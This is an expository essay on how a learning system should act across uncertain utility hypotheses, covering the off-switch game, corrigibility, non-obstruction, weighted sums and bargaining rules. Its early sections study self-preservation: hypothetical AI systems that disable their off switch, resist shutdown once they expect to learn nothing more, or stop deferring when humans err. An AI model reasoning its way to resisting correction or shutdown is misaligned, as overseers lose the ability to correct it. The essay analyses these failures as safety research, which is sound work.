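Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, deferring never has a lower expected utility than the best alternative. Its advantage over switching off is the expected gain from good actions that the human allows, E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0). Its advantage over acting is the expected harm from bad actions that she prevents, E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0). The incentive to defer is the smaller of the two, and it is positive as long as the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes. With the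 park's weights for T and −T, 0.40 and 0.10, the robot is 80% sure that planting is good. Acting is worth 0.6 and deferring 0.8, so the incentive is 0.2.

The human's decision must depend on what she wants. If she pressed the switch at random, or if the robot modelled her as doing so, deferring would be worth some fraction of the value of acting, so it could never beat the better of acting and switching off. The same is true if she can't tell whether the proposed design has trees or lawn, because her decision then doesn't separate T from −T.

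### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Deferring scores 1 − e under T and −e under −T. However small e is, deferring is no longer a Pareto improvement on switching off, because the human sometimes approves trees that visitors don't want, or on planting at once, because she sometimes rejects trees that they do want.

Letting the human choose between trees and lawn, instead of only accepting or rejecting trees, restores part of the advantage. Asking then scores 1 − 2e under each hypothesis, so both gain compared with the present park. But planting at once still scores higher under T.

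Expected utility does compare the options. If the robot gives probability p to T, with p at least one half, deferring is worth p − e and planting at once is worth 2p − 1. Deferring is better exactly when e < 1 − p, so the robot defers only when the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with a driverless car whose only passenger is a toddler. The car shouldn't let the child switch it off, because the child is much more likely than the car to be wrong about the driving.

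They also work out the incentive when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, the incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′(U) measures how much the human's approval increases as the action gets better, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. Deference becomes more attractive when the robot is more uncertain or the human responds more strongly to the difference between good and bad actions. It becomes less attractive when the robot strongly expects the action to be good or bad.

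Later work removed some of the special assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief about U and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends information about her preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate her utilities. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If her rationality is limited, the robot's uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for it to leave the switch alone.

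Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that even small errors undermine the promise of the original result. In his example, Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always approves exactly the bookings she prefers, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But her answer might be misleading because she is lying or deceiving herself, or because Rob misheard her. If this happens with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. If he were more confident that Alice would want the hotel, an even smaller error rate would stop him from asking.

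Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer. With an error rate of 2%, listening and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer, while leaving the decision to her is worth slightly less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. But that theorem doesn't guarantee deference, because an agent can listen to the answer and still do what it planned.

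Neth accepts the obvious reply that a robot with reasonable prior beliefs shouldn't defer to the human when it knows better, as with the toddler. But making the robot uncertain was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and a correct prior over preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. He also considers making the robot ignore the possibility of misleading answers. That would make it worse at tasks that require an accurate model of people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, so developers would be unlikely to use it for important work.

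Designers could instead raise the weight of −T above what the evidence supports, so that the robot defers more often. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, the value to the human is highest when the robot's uncertainty matches the evidence, and the loss from exaggerating it grows with the number of actions to choose from. For a single decision, the loss can be small. If the robot is rightly 99% sure that planting is good and the human errs 5% of the time, planting at once is worth 0.98 and deferring 0.94. A designer with any doubts about the prior might accept the loss of 0.04 to give the human a chance to stop a mistake.

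Neth has a second argument, which doesn't depend on human error. The theorem about free information holds for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases can rationally refuse free information, because the information might mislead it. So can one that uses ranges of probabilities instead of precise numbers. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent can't be sure it will do it. Neth doesn't claim to know how often real systems would refuse to learn, but he argues that a single failure could be irreversible and that nobody has given good reasons to expect such failures to be rare. His first argument, from misleading answers, seems more worrying because it requires only ordinary mistakes by people and nothing unusual of the robot.

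### A true utility outside the set

Deference also depends on the hypothesis set including the true utility function. The online reference entry *Corrigibility* (the property of letting people correct or shut down a system) gives the example of a system that tries to make people happy and has only two hypotheses left, that a certain opiate makes people happiest or that a certain stimulant does. When people resist the opiate, the system concludes that they must want the stimulant. It would also resist being turned off, because under both hypotheses people are better off with one of the drugs.

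If the set also contained the opposites of these two hypotheses, the system could instead explain the resistance by supposing that people want neither drug. Sets closed under negation leave out so little, which makes them useful here but also causes trouble for the Pareto criterion. They can still omit the truth. If the visitors most want a playground, no combination of T, Q and their opposites will reveal it.

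### Nothing left to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes the human's decision the only source of information. If the robot can learn what people want from other sources, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide for itself. In the example with values of 1 and −1, suppose the robot can disable the switch and consult a survey that is right 90% of the time. Acting only when the survey is favourable has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4, compared with 0.3 for deferring to a human who errs 20% of the time.

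*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this problem between Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. In the essay's example, an AI thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When its programmers rush to switch it off, it can let them, since they probably know better than it does what they want. Or it can refuse, gather information until it knows which of the three hypotheses is right, and then fill the universe with the corresponding object. If all three are wrong, gathering information won't protect people.

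Russell replied that continuing to observe is itself an action, so the AI should propose it and wait for permission unless it is certain of the human's answer. Observing is not a concern if it is guaranteed to be harmless. He also replied that the AI could become certain of a terrible utility function only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. Even if the prior excluded the true function, people would probably still do much better than by their own efforts if it included one so close that maximising it gave them 99.9% of the achievable value.

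Yudkowsky answered that the AI stops learning, even if it is still uncertain, once it no longer expects further evidence to resolve its remaining uncertainty. Since it can foresee this, it has reason to protect itself from shutdown beforehand. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to state would end up far from human values. According to the essay, Yudkowsky's argument holds if the AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct; otherwise, Russell's does.

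Russell's second reply depends on having a wide enough hypothesis set, which is an argument for including opposites. But including the right hypothesis doesn't help if no available evidence distinguishes it from its opposite. Suppose the AI has learned all it can and still gives T a probability of 0.6 and −T 0.4. Planting trees then has a higher expected utility than leaving the park alone, and if the AI doesn't expect to learn anything more from the human's decision, it has no reason to let her prevent the planting.

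One response is to make systems accept correction without relying on their uncertainty. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to its goal, and proposes a way to transform a given goal into a corrigible version. An AI with such a goal could accept correction even if it had nothing left to learn.

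### Non-obstruction

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, starts from what people could still achieve with the system running. For each goal P they might have, imagine that they pursue P as well as they can, once with the system on and once with it off. The system is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every P in the set,

V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off),

where V(P, on) and V(P, off) are the values, measured by P itself, that people could achieve in the two situations. This is a Pareto test with the system's absence as the baseline. It also scores each goal in its own case, because people who want trees and people who want lawn would use the system differently.

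The test can therefore work for a set closed under negation. Suppose the visitors could use their own tools to move the park to x = 0.3 if they wanted trees, or x = −0.3 if they wanted lawn. Both goals score 0.3 with the system off. A machine that did whatever gardening the visitors asked for might move the park to 0.9 or −0.9, a gain of 0.6 for each goal. A machine that planted trees everywhere and stopped anyone from removing them would score 1 under T but −1 under −T, so it would obstruct −T. Turner's simplest example of a system that could help with a goal and its opposite gives people a lot of money and then shuts itself off.

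The test doesn't require the system to work out what the visitors want, which makes it attractive when evidence can't separate T from −T. But it does require the visitors to act on what they want. If somebody mislabelled the seed packets, so that attempts to grow lawn produced trees, visitors who wanted lawn might reach x = 0.3, a score of −0.3. The gardening machine would take them to 0.9 and lower the score to −0.9. People who always choose the worst option for themselves would have the same trouble with any powerful tool. The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) predict the same actions, so the machine's effect on the park is the same for both, and any gain under R is an equal loss under −R.

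Non-obstruction also has the weakness of any rule that lets a single hypothesis block a change. Suppose the visitors can't yet tell which of two goals they have. Their present plan would fully achieve one and 40% of the other, and the system knows a plan that would achieve 99% of the first and nearly all of the second. Under non-obstruction, the system isn't allowed to tell them about this plan, because the advice would make the first goal's outcome 1% worse. Turner has suggested allowing a small margin, for example by requiring the system to preserve at least 98% of what people could achieve for each goal without it. The system could then give the advice.

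Some goals don't belong in the set. For example, any AI system obstructs the goal that nobody should ever switch on an AI. And if the set contains both human welfare and its exact opposite, a system that prevents people from torturing each other fails the test, because it makes the opposite goal harder to achieve. Including the opposite of every goal does no harm when the goals concern trees and lawn, but a designer who wanted the system to prevent atrocities would have to leave some opposites out.

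## Weighted sums of the hypotheses

Pareto-optimality ignores the learner's estimate of how likely each hypothesis is. The obvious alternative is to multiply each hypothesis's score by its weight and choose the policy with the highest total. Two classic theorems show that any choice that respects the Pareto criterion maximises some weighted sum, which seems to support this approach. But the theorems don't specify the weights, and when the set includes exact opposites, every policy maximises one of these sums.

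### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published his aggregation theorem in 1955. He had in mind a planner choosing for many people, but we can put hypotheses in place of the people. The theorem then has three premises:

1. The system ranks policies by the expected value of some utility function V of its own.
2. Each hypothesis also ranks policies by expected utility.
3. If two policies are equally good under every hypothesis, the system is indifferent between them. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

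It follows that V is, as Mongin (1994) puts it, an affine function of the other utilities, V = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b. By the third premise, policies with the same scores have the same V, so V depends only on U₁(π), …, Uₙ(π). By the first two premises, a lottery between two policies averages their scores and their values of V in the same proportions. A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant.

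These premises allow negative coefficients. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* points out that Harsanyi's 1955 paper used only the indifference version of the Pareto principle. If the system must also prefer every Pareto improvement, we can choose positive coefficients. When the set is closed under negation, this stronger requirement adds nothing, because there are no Pareto improvements. The signs also hardly matter in that case, since a negative coefficient on U has the same effect as a positive one on −U.

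In the park, the theorem therefore requires only that V = αx + βy + b, where α and β can be any numbers. A system with V = −x − y, which favors lawn and loudspeakers, passes the test with weights of 1 on T and Q and 2 on −T and −Q. Only systems whose V depends on something not in any hypothesis, such as the number of benches, fail.

### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, does not require Harsanyi's assumption that the system already maximises the expected value of something. In its simplest form, it assumes that there are finitely many states of the world, that each decision rule has an expected loss in each state, and that rules can be randomised. Under these assumptions, a rule minimises average loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in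 at least one.

With hypotheses as the states, this becomes a theorem about policies. *A fungibility theorem* states it for any list of values a person might care about. The essay credits the result to an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong and says that the proof is essentially the same as Wald's. The premise about randomising becomes a convexity condition, which requires that for any two policies and any weighting, some policy has scores equal to the weighted average of theirs. Every Pareto-optimal policy then maximises c₁U₁ + … + cₙUₙ for some non-negative numbers c₁, …, cₙ, not all zero. If we plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its scores, the achievable points form a convex set. No achievable point is better than a Pareto-optimal point in every coordinate, so a flat surface through the Pareto-optimal point can separate the achievable points from the better ones. The slope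 of that surface gives the numbers c₁, …, cₙ.

Without the convexity condition, a Pareto-optimal design may not maximise any weighted sum. Suppose the only hypotheses are T and Q, and the system must choose one of the designs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) without randomising. The third is Pareto-optimal, but whatever the weights, one of the others has a higher weighted sum. If the system can also toss a coin between the first two, it can average (0.5, 0.5), a Pareto improvement on (0.4, 0.4).

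Conversely, a design that maximises a weighted sum is Pareto-optimal if all the weights are positive, but it may not be if a weight is zero. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states the result as an equivalence and allows zero weights. But with a weight of 1 on T and 0 on Q, the design (1, −1) maximises the sum even though (1, 1) is a Pareto improvement on it.

Commenters on *A fungibility theorem* also disputed how much it proves. One pointed out that a procedure can choose a Pareto-optimal option every time and still need different weights for different sets of options, so it need not be equivalent to maximising any single sum. The reply was that someone with a prior over future choices can apply the theorem once, to the procedure as a whole. This is true, but a different prior would give different weights, so the theorem doesn't single out a sum that anyone ought to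 maximise.

### Opposites cancel

If the set is closed under negation, the same weights satisfy the theorem for every policy. When U and −U have equal weight in every pair, the total is zero for every policy, so every policy maximises it. For a design in the interior of the square, such as (0.3, −0.2), only these weights work, because any others give x or y a non-zero coefficient, and the total is then maximised only on the edge.

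To get any guidance, the system has to use particular weights. The natural ones are the probabilities w(U) that the learner already has, which turns the criterion into maximising expected utility over the hypotheses. Each pair then contributes

w(U)·U + w(−U)·(−U) = (w(U) − w(−U))·U.

In the park, the total is (0.40 − 0.10)x + (0.35 − 0.15)y = 0.3x + 0.2y. The best design is (1, 1), which scores 0.5. The present park scores 0 and the bare lawn with loudspeakers scores −0.5.

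Only the difference between the weights of a hypothesis and its opposite affects the choice. The system would choose the same design if T had a weight of 0.30, −T had none, and the remaining 0.20 belonged to the hypothesis that visitors don't care about the park. The sum therefore responds gradually to evidence, unlike the Pareto criterion. After the 20 answers that favour trees by 17 million to one, including −T in a weighted sum with T lowers the coefficient of x only from 1 to 0.99999988.

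The chosen design can still change abruptly. With weights of 0.251 on T and 0.249 on −T, the system plants trees everywhere, but if the weights were swapped, it would plant none. This is not very worrying, because the learner estimates that the two extremes differ in value by only 0.004 in either case. A more serious limitation is that evidence can't always change the relative weights. For pairs such as (p, R) and (−p, −R), which predict the same behaviour, the prior alone determines which hypothesis has more weight, and therefore which design is chosen.

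### Balanced Pareto optimality

Marcus Hutter reached the same criterion from the theory of reinforcement learning. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, regards Pareto-optimality as necessary for an optimal agent but too weak, because in practice one might accept a small loss in a few environments for a large gain in many. He calls a policy balanced Pareto-optimal if no such exchange is worthwhile. For utility hypotheses, this means that for every alternative π′,

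Σ w(U)·(U(π) − U(π′)) ≥ 0.

The condition requires that no switch from π to another option π′ produces weighted gains greater than the weighted losses. Moving the park from (0, 0) to (1, 1) produces weighted gains of 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75 and weighted losses of 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25, so the present park fails. Moving from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) produces gains of 0.5 and losses of 1.5, and no other move from (1, 1) does better than break even, so that design passes. The condition holds exactly when π maximises the weighted sum, but this form shows that a loss under some hypotheses does not by itself rule out a switch, because each loss counts only in proportion to its hypothesis's weight.

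Hutter also shows that if only one hypothesis loses from a switch, any other can gain at most that loss multiplied by the ratio of the loser's weight to its own. T has four times the weight of −T, so if T alone lost 2, −T could gain as much as 8 without making the switch worthwhile. If the weights favour short programs, a loss in one environment can bring only a smaller gain in a simpler environment, but possibly a much larger one in a more complicated environment.

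Any arbitrariness in the weights carries over to this criterion. Leike and Hutter show how severe the problem can be for AIXI, whose weights depend on the choice of programming language. In one construction, the agent has two actions at each step, and only rewards in the first m steps count. They choose a language in which every program begins with m arbitrary bits, where each 1 swaps the two actions at the corresponding step. Every environment then comes in 2^m equally weighted versions, one for each pattern of swaps. If an action leads to a reward in one version, the other action does so in another. On average, rewards don't depend on the agent's actions, so every policy is optimal.

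Another construction gives a very high weight to an environment in which any departure from a chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter can use such weights to make any computable policy almost optimal, including one that does nothing. They consider the languages behind both constructions unnatural, and the first language has to change whenever the agent's lifetime does. But nobody has found a convincing definition of a natural language that would exclude them. A learner that can ask people what they want is in a better position, at least on questions that people's answers can settle.

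### The same preferences on a different scale

Hutter's rewards all lie between zero and a fixed maximum, so he can add them up across environments. Utility hypotheses have no common scale. The functions −y and −10y represent the same preferences, but if the designer writes −Q as −10y, the y term in the park becomes 0.35y − 1.5y = −1.15y. The best design is then (1, −1), with music everywhere, although the learner still assigns more than twice as much probability to visitors wanting quiet as to their wanting music.

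If we write −Q as −sy, quiet wins as long as 0.35 − 0.15s is positive, or s is below about 2.33. The Pareto criterion doesn't have this problem of depending on scale, because rescaling a utility function doesn't change which policies are better by it.

Economists face the same difficulty when they compare one person's gains with another's. Pivato (2009) observes in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that if such comparisons are meaningless, all Pareto-efficient outcomes are equally desirable. In the park, that would again include every design. Pivato looks for a middle way in which comparisons are possible but only approximate. Approximate comparisons can be enough to choose a design. If the designer knows only that s lies between 1 and 2, the coefficient of y lies between 0.05 and 0.20, so quiet is the better choice throughout that range. If s could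 be as high as 3, the sign of the coefficient is uncertain.

A system in that position could keep a range of weighted sums and prefer one policy to another only when every sum ranks it higher. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon give a version of Harsanyi's theorem for preferences like these, which leave some pairs of options unranked. They represent society's preferences by a set of aggregation rules instead of a single one.

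The exact opposites U and −U have the same spread of values, so any method that sets a utility function's scale from its spread gives them the same scale. Such a method also treats −y and −10y alike. The difference in weight between the two hypotheses in each pair then determines the sign of that pair's contribution, and the park's best design is again (1, 1). The methods disagree only when the system has to trade off one pair against another.

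### Normalising by range or variance

Philosophers face a similar problem with moral uncertainty, which is the problem of how to act when one doesn't know which moral theory is right. Moral theories, like utility hypotheses, may lack a common unit, so philosophers have worked on ways to rescale them. One proposal is to rescale each utility function so that the difference between its best and worst options is 1. Another is to make its variance across the options 1, which takes the middling options into account as well as the extremes.

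Suppose the city can afford only one change to the park, trees at (1, 0) or quiet at (0, 1). The system divides 0.3x by the range or standard deviation of x, and 0.2y by the same measure of y. It weights all listed options equally when calculating the variance. The present park always scores 0.

| Options besides the present park | Trees, by range | Quiet, by range | Trees, by variance | Quiet, by variance |
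|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, quiet | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Trees, quiet, bare lawn | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Trees, quiet, bare lawn, a second quiet design | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Trees win at first. Adding a bare lawn at (−1, 0) doubles the range of x, which halves the score for trees, so quiet wins. Using variance instead of range leads to the same reversal. The lawn scores below zero and the system would never choose it, so it is hard to see why adding it should change which of the two good options wins.

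The last row shows a problem that only variance has, which is that the result depends on how finely the designer divides up the options. If somebody splits the quiet design into two versions with slightly different fences, both at (0, 1), the variance of y increases and trees win again.

The designer can avoid both reversals by calculating the scale once, over all possible outcomes, not just the available ones. But range then depends on the most extreme outcome anybody thinks of. If the list includes a permanent siren at y = −99, the range of y is 100, and noise has almost no effect on ordinary decisions about the park. Variance is less sensitive to a single extreme if that outcome has a low probability, but calculating it requires a probability distribution over all possible outcomes, and no distribution is obviously right.

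Both methods also lose information about how much a choice matters, because they make the spreads equal. People might barely notice the difference between the options under one hypothesis and suffer badly from the wrong choice under another. This seems a real drawback when there is independent evidence of how much people care. Without such evidence, some convention is unavoidable, and one that treats U and −U alike at least gives each pair's combined term the right sign whenever the correct hypothesis in the pair has the larger weight.

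### One hypothesis with enormous stakes

Without normalisation, a very unlikely hypothesis can dominate the sum if its utilities are large enough. Including its exact opposite reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Suppose a third feature z of the park runs from −1 to 1, and two more hypotheses have utilities 10,000z and −10,000z, with weights of 0.0011 and 0.0009. Together they contribute 0.0002 × 10,000z = 2z, which outweighs trees and quiet together, so the system would give up both to get z. For the pair to count for less than trees and quiet, its two weights would have to differ by less than 0.00005, and few learners can estimate probabilities that precisely.

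The utility monster raises the same worry about people. In a comment on an essay about Harsanyi's theorem, Nebel objected that the theorem's premises don't imply that such a monster is possible. That would require a further assumption, such as that utilities are unbounded. If each person's utility has an upper limit, no one person's utility can make the total arbitrarily large.

Bounding the utilities helps only if the limit is the same for every hypothesis. The functions 10,000z and −10y are both bounded already. If all utilities must lie between −1 and 1, a hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 can change the comparison between two policies by at most 0.002, which removes the problem. But a designer who fits every hypothesis to that interval has normalised by range, so the objections to that method apply. The designer also can no longer take a small chance of a disaster as seriously as it deserves.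 A common limit far above the stakes of ordinary decisions would be a compromise, though somebody would still have to choose it.

### When the weights shift

So far, all the hypotheses have used the same probabilities for a policy's outcomes. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers a machine that serves several principals (the people or organisations it acts for) who differ in their beliefs as well as their utilities. In that case, Harsanyi's fixed weights no longer produce all the Pareto-optimal policies.

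In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If their robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from sharing. A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum after seeing the cake couldn't do this. Whatever the colour, it would give everything to Bob if Alice's weight were below 1/3, split the cake if her weight were between 1/3 and 2/3, and give everything to Alice if her weight were above 2/3.

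The solution is to multiply each principal's weight by the probability they assigned to what the machine has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight, so she gets the cake. Critch and Russell prove that Pareto-optimal policies have this form, where each principal's utility is estimated from their own beliefs. If the principals share the same beliefs, the weights keep their original ratio and the result reduces to Harsanyi's.

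Two principals with exactly opposite utilities can both expect to gain from the same policy if their beliefs differ. Suppose Tina wants trees, with utility x, and Leo wants lawn, with utility −x. Tina thinks there is an 80% chance of rain, and Leo thinks there is a 20% chance. The system's policy is to set x = 1 (trees) if it rains and x = −1 (lawn) if it doesn't. Tina expects a utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and so does Leo. If each starts with a weight of 0.5 and it rains, Tina's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Leo's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The weighted sum is then 0.4x − 0.1x = 0.3x, so the system plants trees.

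The proof that opposites block every improvement doesn't apply here, because it requires both sides to use the same probabilities. If Tina's probability of rain is p and Leo's is q, their expected gains add up to 2(p − q), which is zero when p = q. Their actual gains always add up to zero, since one of them wins 1 and the other loses 1. They both accept the policy only because their probabilities of rain differ, and they would have no reason to accept it if they settled that disagreement first.

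Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the idea in a simulated grid. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeeded. The other wanted goal 2 and believed they failed 20% of the time. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the odds in favour of the first principal by 1/0.8. After eight successes, those odds were about six times higher and the agent turned towards goal 1. The second principal's expected reward then dropped sharply. Desai and colleagues point out that a losing principal may be tempted to end the cooperation then.

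They also admit that the rule is somewhat counterintuitive for people, because it gives a better forecaster more influence over what the machine tries to achieve. Being right about rain doesn't seem to make Tina's wish for trees more important than Leo's wish for a lawn.

For utility hypotheses, the same calculation is much easier to defend. When the system asks visitors a question and their answers are 90% reliable, T gives the answer "trees" a probability of 0.9 and −T gives it 0.1. Multiplying the weights by these numbers is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence. The different probabilities also explain why following the answer improves the score of both hypotheses when each is scored in the case where it is true. T and −T make different predictions about the answer, just as Tina and Leo do about the weather, but here the prediction concerns what the system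 is trying to find out.

The designer still has to update the weights using the learner's own probabilities, not the beliefs that each hypothesis attributes to the human. Suppose that in Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Bob turns out to have the two tens. A system that treated the two hypotheses about Alice as principals, each with the beliefs it attributes to her, would shift weight towards the hypothesis that she wants to lose, because under that hypothesis she expected Bob to have the tens. But she may have misjudged the cards. If the learner assigns those cards the same probability under both hypotheses, they are no evidence of what she wants.

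## Bargaining between hypotheses

A weighted sum requires a common scale for the hypotheses, and maximizing it will sacrifice one of them completely if the others gain enough. Bargaining theory has rules that avoid both problems. Economists use them to work out what people should agree to when anyone can refuse and fall back on the baseline. Here, each hypothesis takes the place of a person, and the system calculates the agreement from the hypotheses' scores.

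### The Nash solution

John Nash's solution, from 1950, considers only policies under which no party does worse than at the baseline b. Among these, it picks the policy that maximises the product of the gains,

(U₁(π) − U₁(b)) × … × (Uₙ(π) − Uₙ(b)).

Suppose the park's only hypotheses are T and Q, and the city can afford only designs with x + y ≤ 1. Measured from the present park, the gains are x and y, and their product is largest at (0.5, 0.5). Maximizing a weighted sum would instead put the whole budget into one feature, unless the weights were equal, in which case every way of dividing the whole budget would score the same. If the designer writes Q as 10y, the product becomes 10xy, which is still largest at (0.5, 0.5). Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the result either, because the constant cancels when the present park's utility is subtracted.

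Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the result must be Pareto-optimal, not depend on the scale of anyone's utility, treat parties alike when their situations are interchangeable, and stay the same if somebody removes an option the rule didn't choose. The normalised sums fail the last condition, since adding the bare lawn changed their choice. Adding the lawn doesn't change the Nash solution as long as the baseline stays the same.

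Restricting the designer to policies without losers also guarantees that, whichever hypothesis in the set is true, the visitors do at least as well as they would have under the baseline, if that is what she would otherwise have used.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. It drops Nash's last condition and gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. If poor soil limits trees to x = 0.5, the Nash solution is still (0.5, 0.5). But T can gain at most 0.5 and Q at most 1, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution is (1/3, 2/3), which gives each two thirds of its maximum.

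Demski's essay on comparing utilities has an example with the same proportions. You can pick up one dollar from the ground and I can pick up another, but if you leave yours, I can take both. The Nash solution gives each of us a dollar. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives me $1.33 and you $0.67, which Demski suspected most readers wouldn't find more appealing. A commenter replied that the baseline should be a dollar each, since each of us can secure that without any agreement, and that both solutions then give each of us a dollar.

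### Geometric UDT

Demski's *Geometric UDT* proposes a bargaining rule for updateless agents, which keep to the policy they chose using their prior. Keeping to it helps when others can predict their behaviour, because nobody can gain by manoeuvring them into changing their minds.

The proposal builds on *Open-minded updatelessness*, an essay by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and SMK. Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Alice faces an opponent who moves first but can perfectly predict her policy. If she is committed to driving on even when he does, he swerves. But she may have made this commitment without ever having thought of a crazy opponent who drives on whatever her policy is. When an open-minded agent becomes aware of such a possibility, it revises its prior to what it should have been at the start, then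 follows the policy it should have chosen.

This openness has a cost. An ordinary opponent can drive on just to make Alice think of crazy ones, after which she may swerve. Macé and his co-authors show that, in general, an agent can't both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that its revised prior recommends. They prefer to follow the policy. They leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values as well, and Demski's rule is one way of being so. It has four steps:

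1. Divide the prior into hypotheses Hᵢ, each with a probability P(Hᵢ).
2. As the baseline b, take the policy of an agent that does update on evidence. This agent might maximise expected utility by its current weights, or draw one hypothesis at random according to those weights and act on it, which is known as Thompson sampling.
3. For each policy π, calculate the gain under each hypothesis, E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, b).
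4. Choose the policy with the largest product of gains and follow it from then on.

Demski suggests that step 4 could also raise each gain to the power P(Hᵢ). In the park with a limited budget, the system would then maximise x^0.40 × y^0.35, which gives T a share of 0.40/0.75, or about 53%. The exponents also make the result depend less on how the designer divides up the prior. If she lists T twice, the plain product becomes x²y, and T's share rises from a half to two thirds. With exponents, the two copies have a weight of 0.20 each and together still contribute x^0.40.

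One commenter objected that if the gains are below 1, the exponents give more weight to improbable hypotheses, because a small power brings a fraction closer to 1. This seems mistaken, since all the gains in this example are below 1 and T still gets the larger share. Multiplying every gain by 100 would multiply the product by the same factor for every policy, so it wouldn't change which policy is chosen.

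Demski designed the rule for nosy hypotheses, such as those that assign equal value to puppies or rainbows in both cases. The machine that updates, which is the baseline, makes whatever people value. This scores 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Always making rainbows would raise the first score to 200 and lower the second to zero, so the bargaining rule excludes it, as Demski intended. But making whichever of the two people don't value also scores 100 and 90, since rainbows then appear in the puppy case and puppies in the rainbow case. The rule can't distinguish this policy from the baseline. The tie disappears if each hypothesis gives even slightly more weight to the case in which it is true.

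Demski describes nosy hypotheses as trading with each other, and some of these trades look odd. Suppose visitors want whatever their site lacks. If they want trees, the soil is poor, and the budget will buy either trees at x = 0.4 or quiet at y = 1. If they want quiet, there is a busy road nearby, and the budget will buy either trees at x = 1 or quiet at y = 0.4. The system learns which case it is in, and each hypothesis gives the two cases equal weight. Giving visitors what they want scores 0.4 under each hypothesis, while doing the reverse scores 1 under each. The system therefore does the reverse, because the product of the gains, 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, is the highest available. Visitors who want trees get quiet, and those who want quiet get trees. This is an improvement if people really care that much about a case that never happened, but if the designer has overestimated how nosy they are,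 visitors get nothing they wanted.

The result is normally Pareto-optimal, so by the complete class theorem it maximises expected utility under some prior. Demski calls this the fair prior and contrasts it with the honest prior, which contains the system's real probabilities. He prefers the fair prior because an updateless agent with an honest prior might completely ignore people's true values, even when the evidence for them is overwhelming.

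### One opposed pair

With the hypotheses T, −T and Q, and the present park as the baseline, the product of the gains is x × (−x) × y, where x is the gain under T and y is the gain under Q. All three gains are non-negative only if x = 0 and y ≥ 0, and the product is then zero for every y. The rule therefore ranks making the park quiet and leaving it alone equally, although making it quiet is a Pareto improvement, so the rule no longer guarantees even Pareto-optimality.

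Demski acknowledged this flaw when a commenter asked whether a single conflicting pair ruins the whole method, so that ignoring the pair would be a Pareto improvement. He answered that it does, unless he had made an error. Giving −T a very small weight doesn't help, because the weights are exponents and zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

The formula does even worse if the designer forgets to exclude policies with losers. At (1, −1), the gains are 1, −1 and −1, and their product is 1. The system would then play music everywhere, although the only hypothesis about noise is that visitors want quiet. Excluding policies with losers removes the general problem, which is that two large losses multiply to a large positive number. Another commenter noticed this problem but thought one could easily assume it away.

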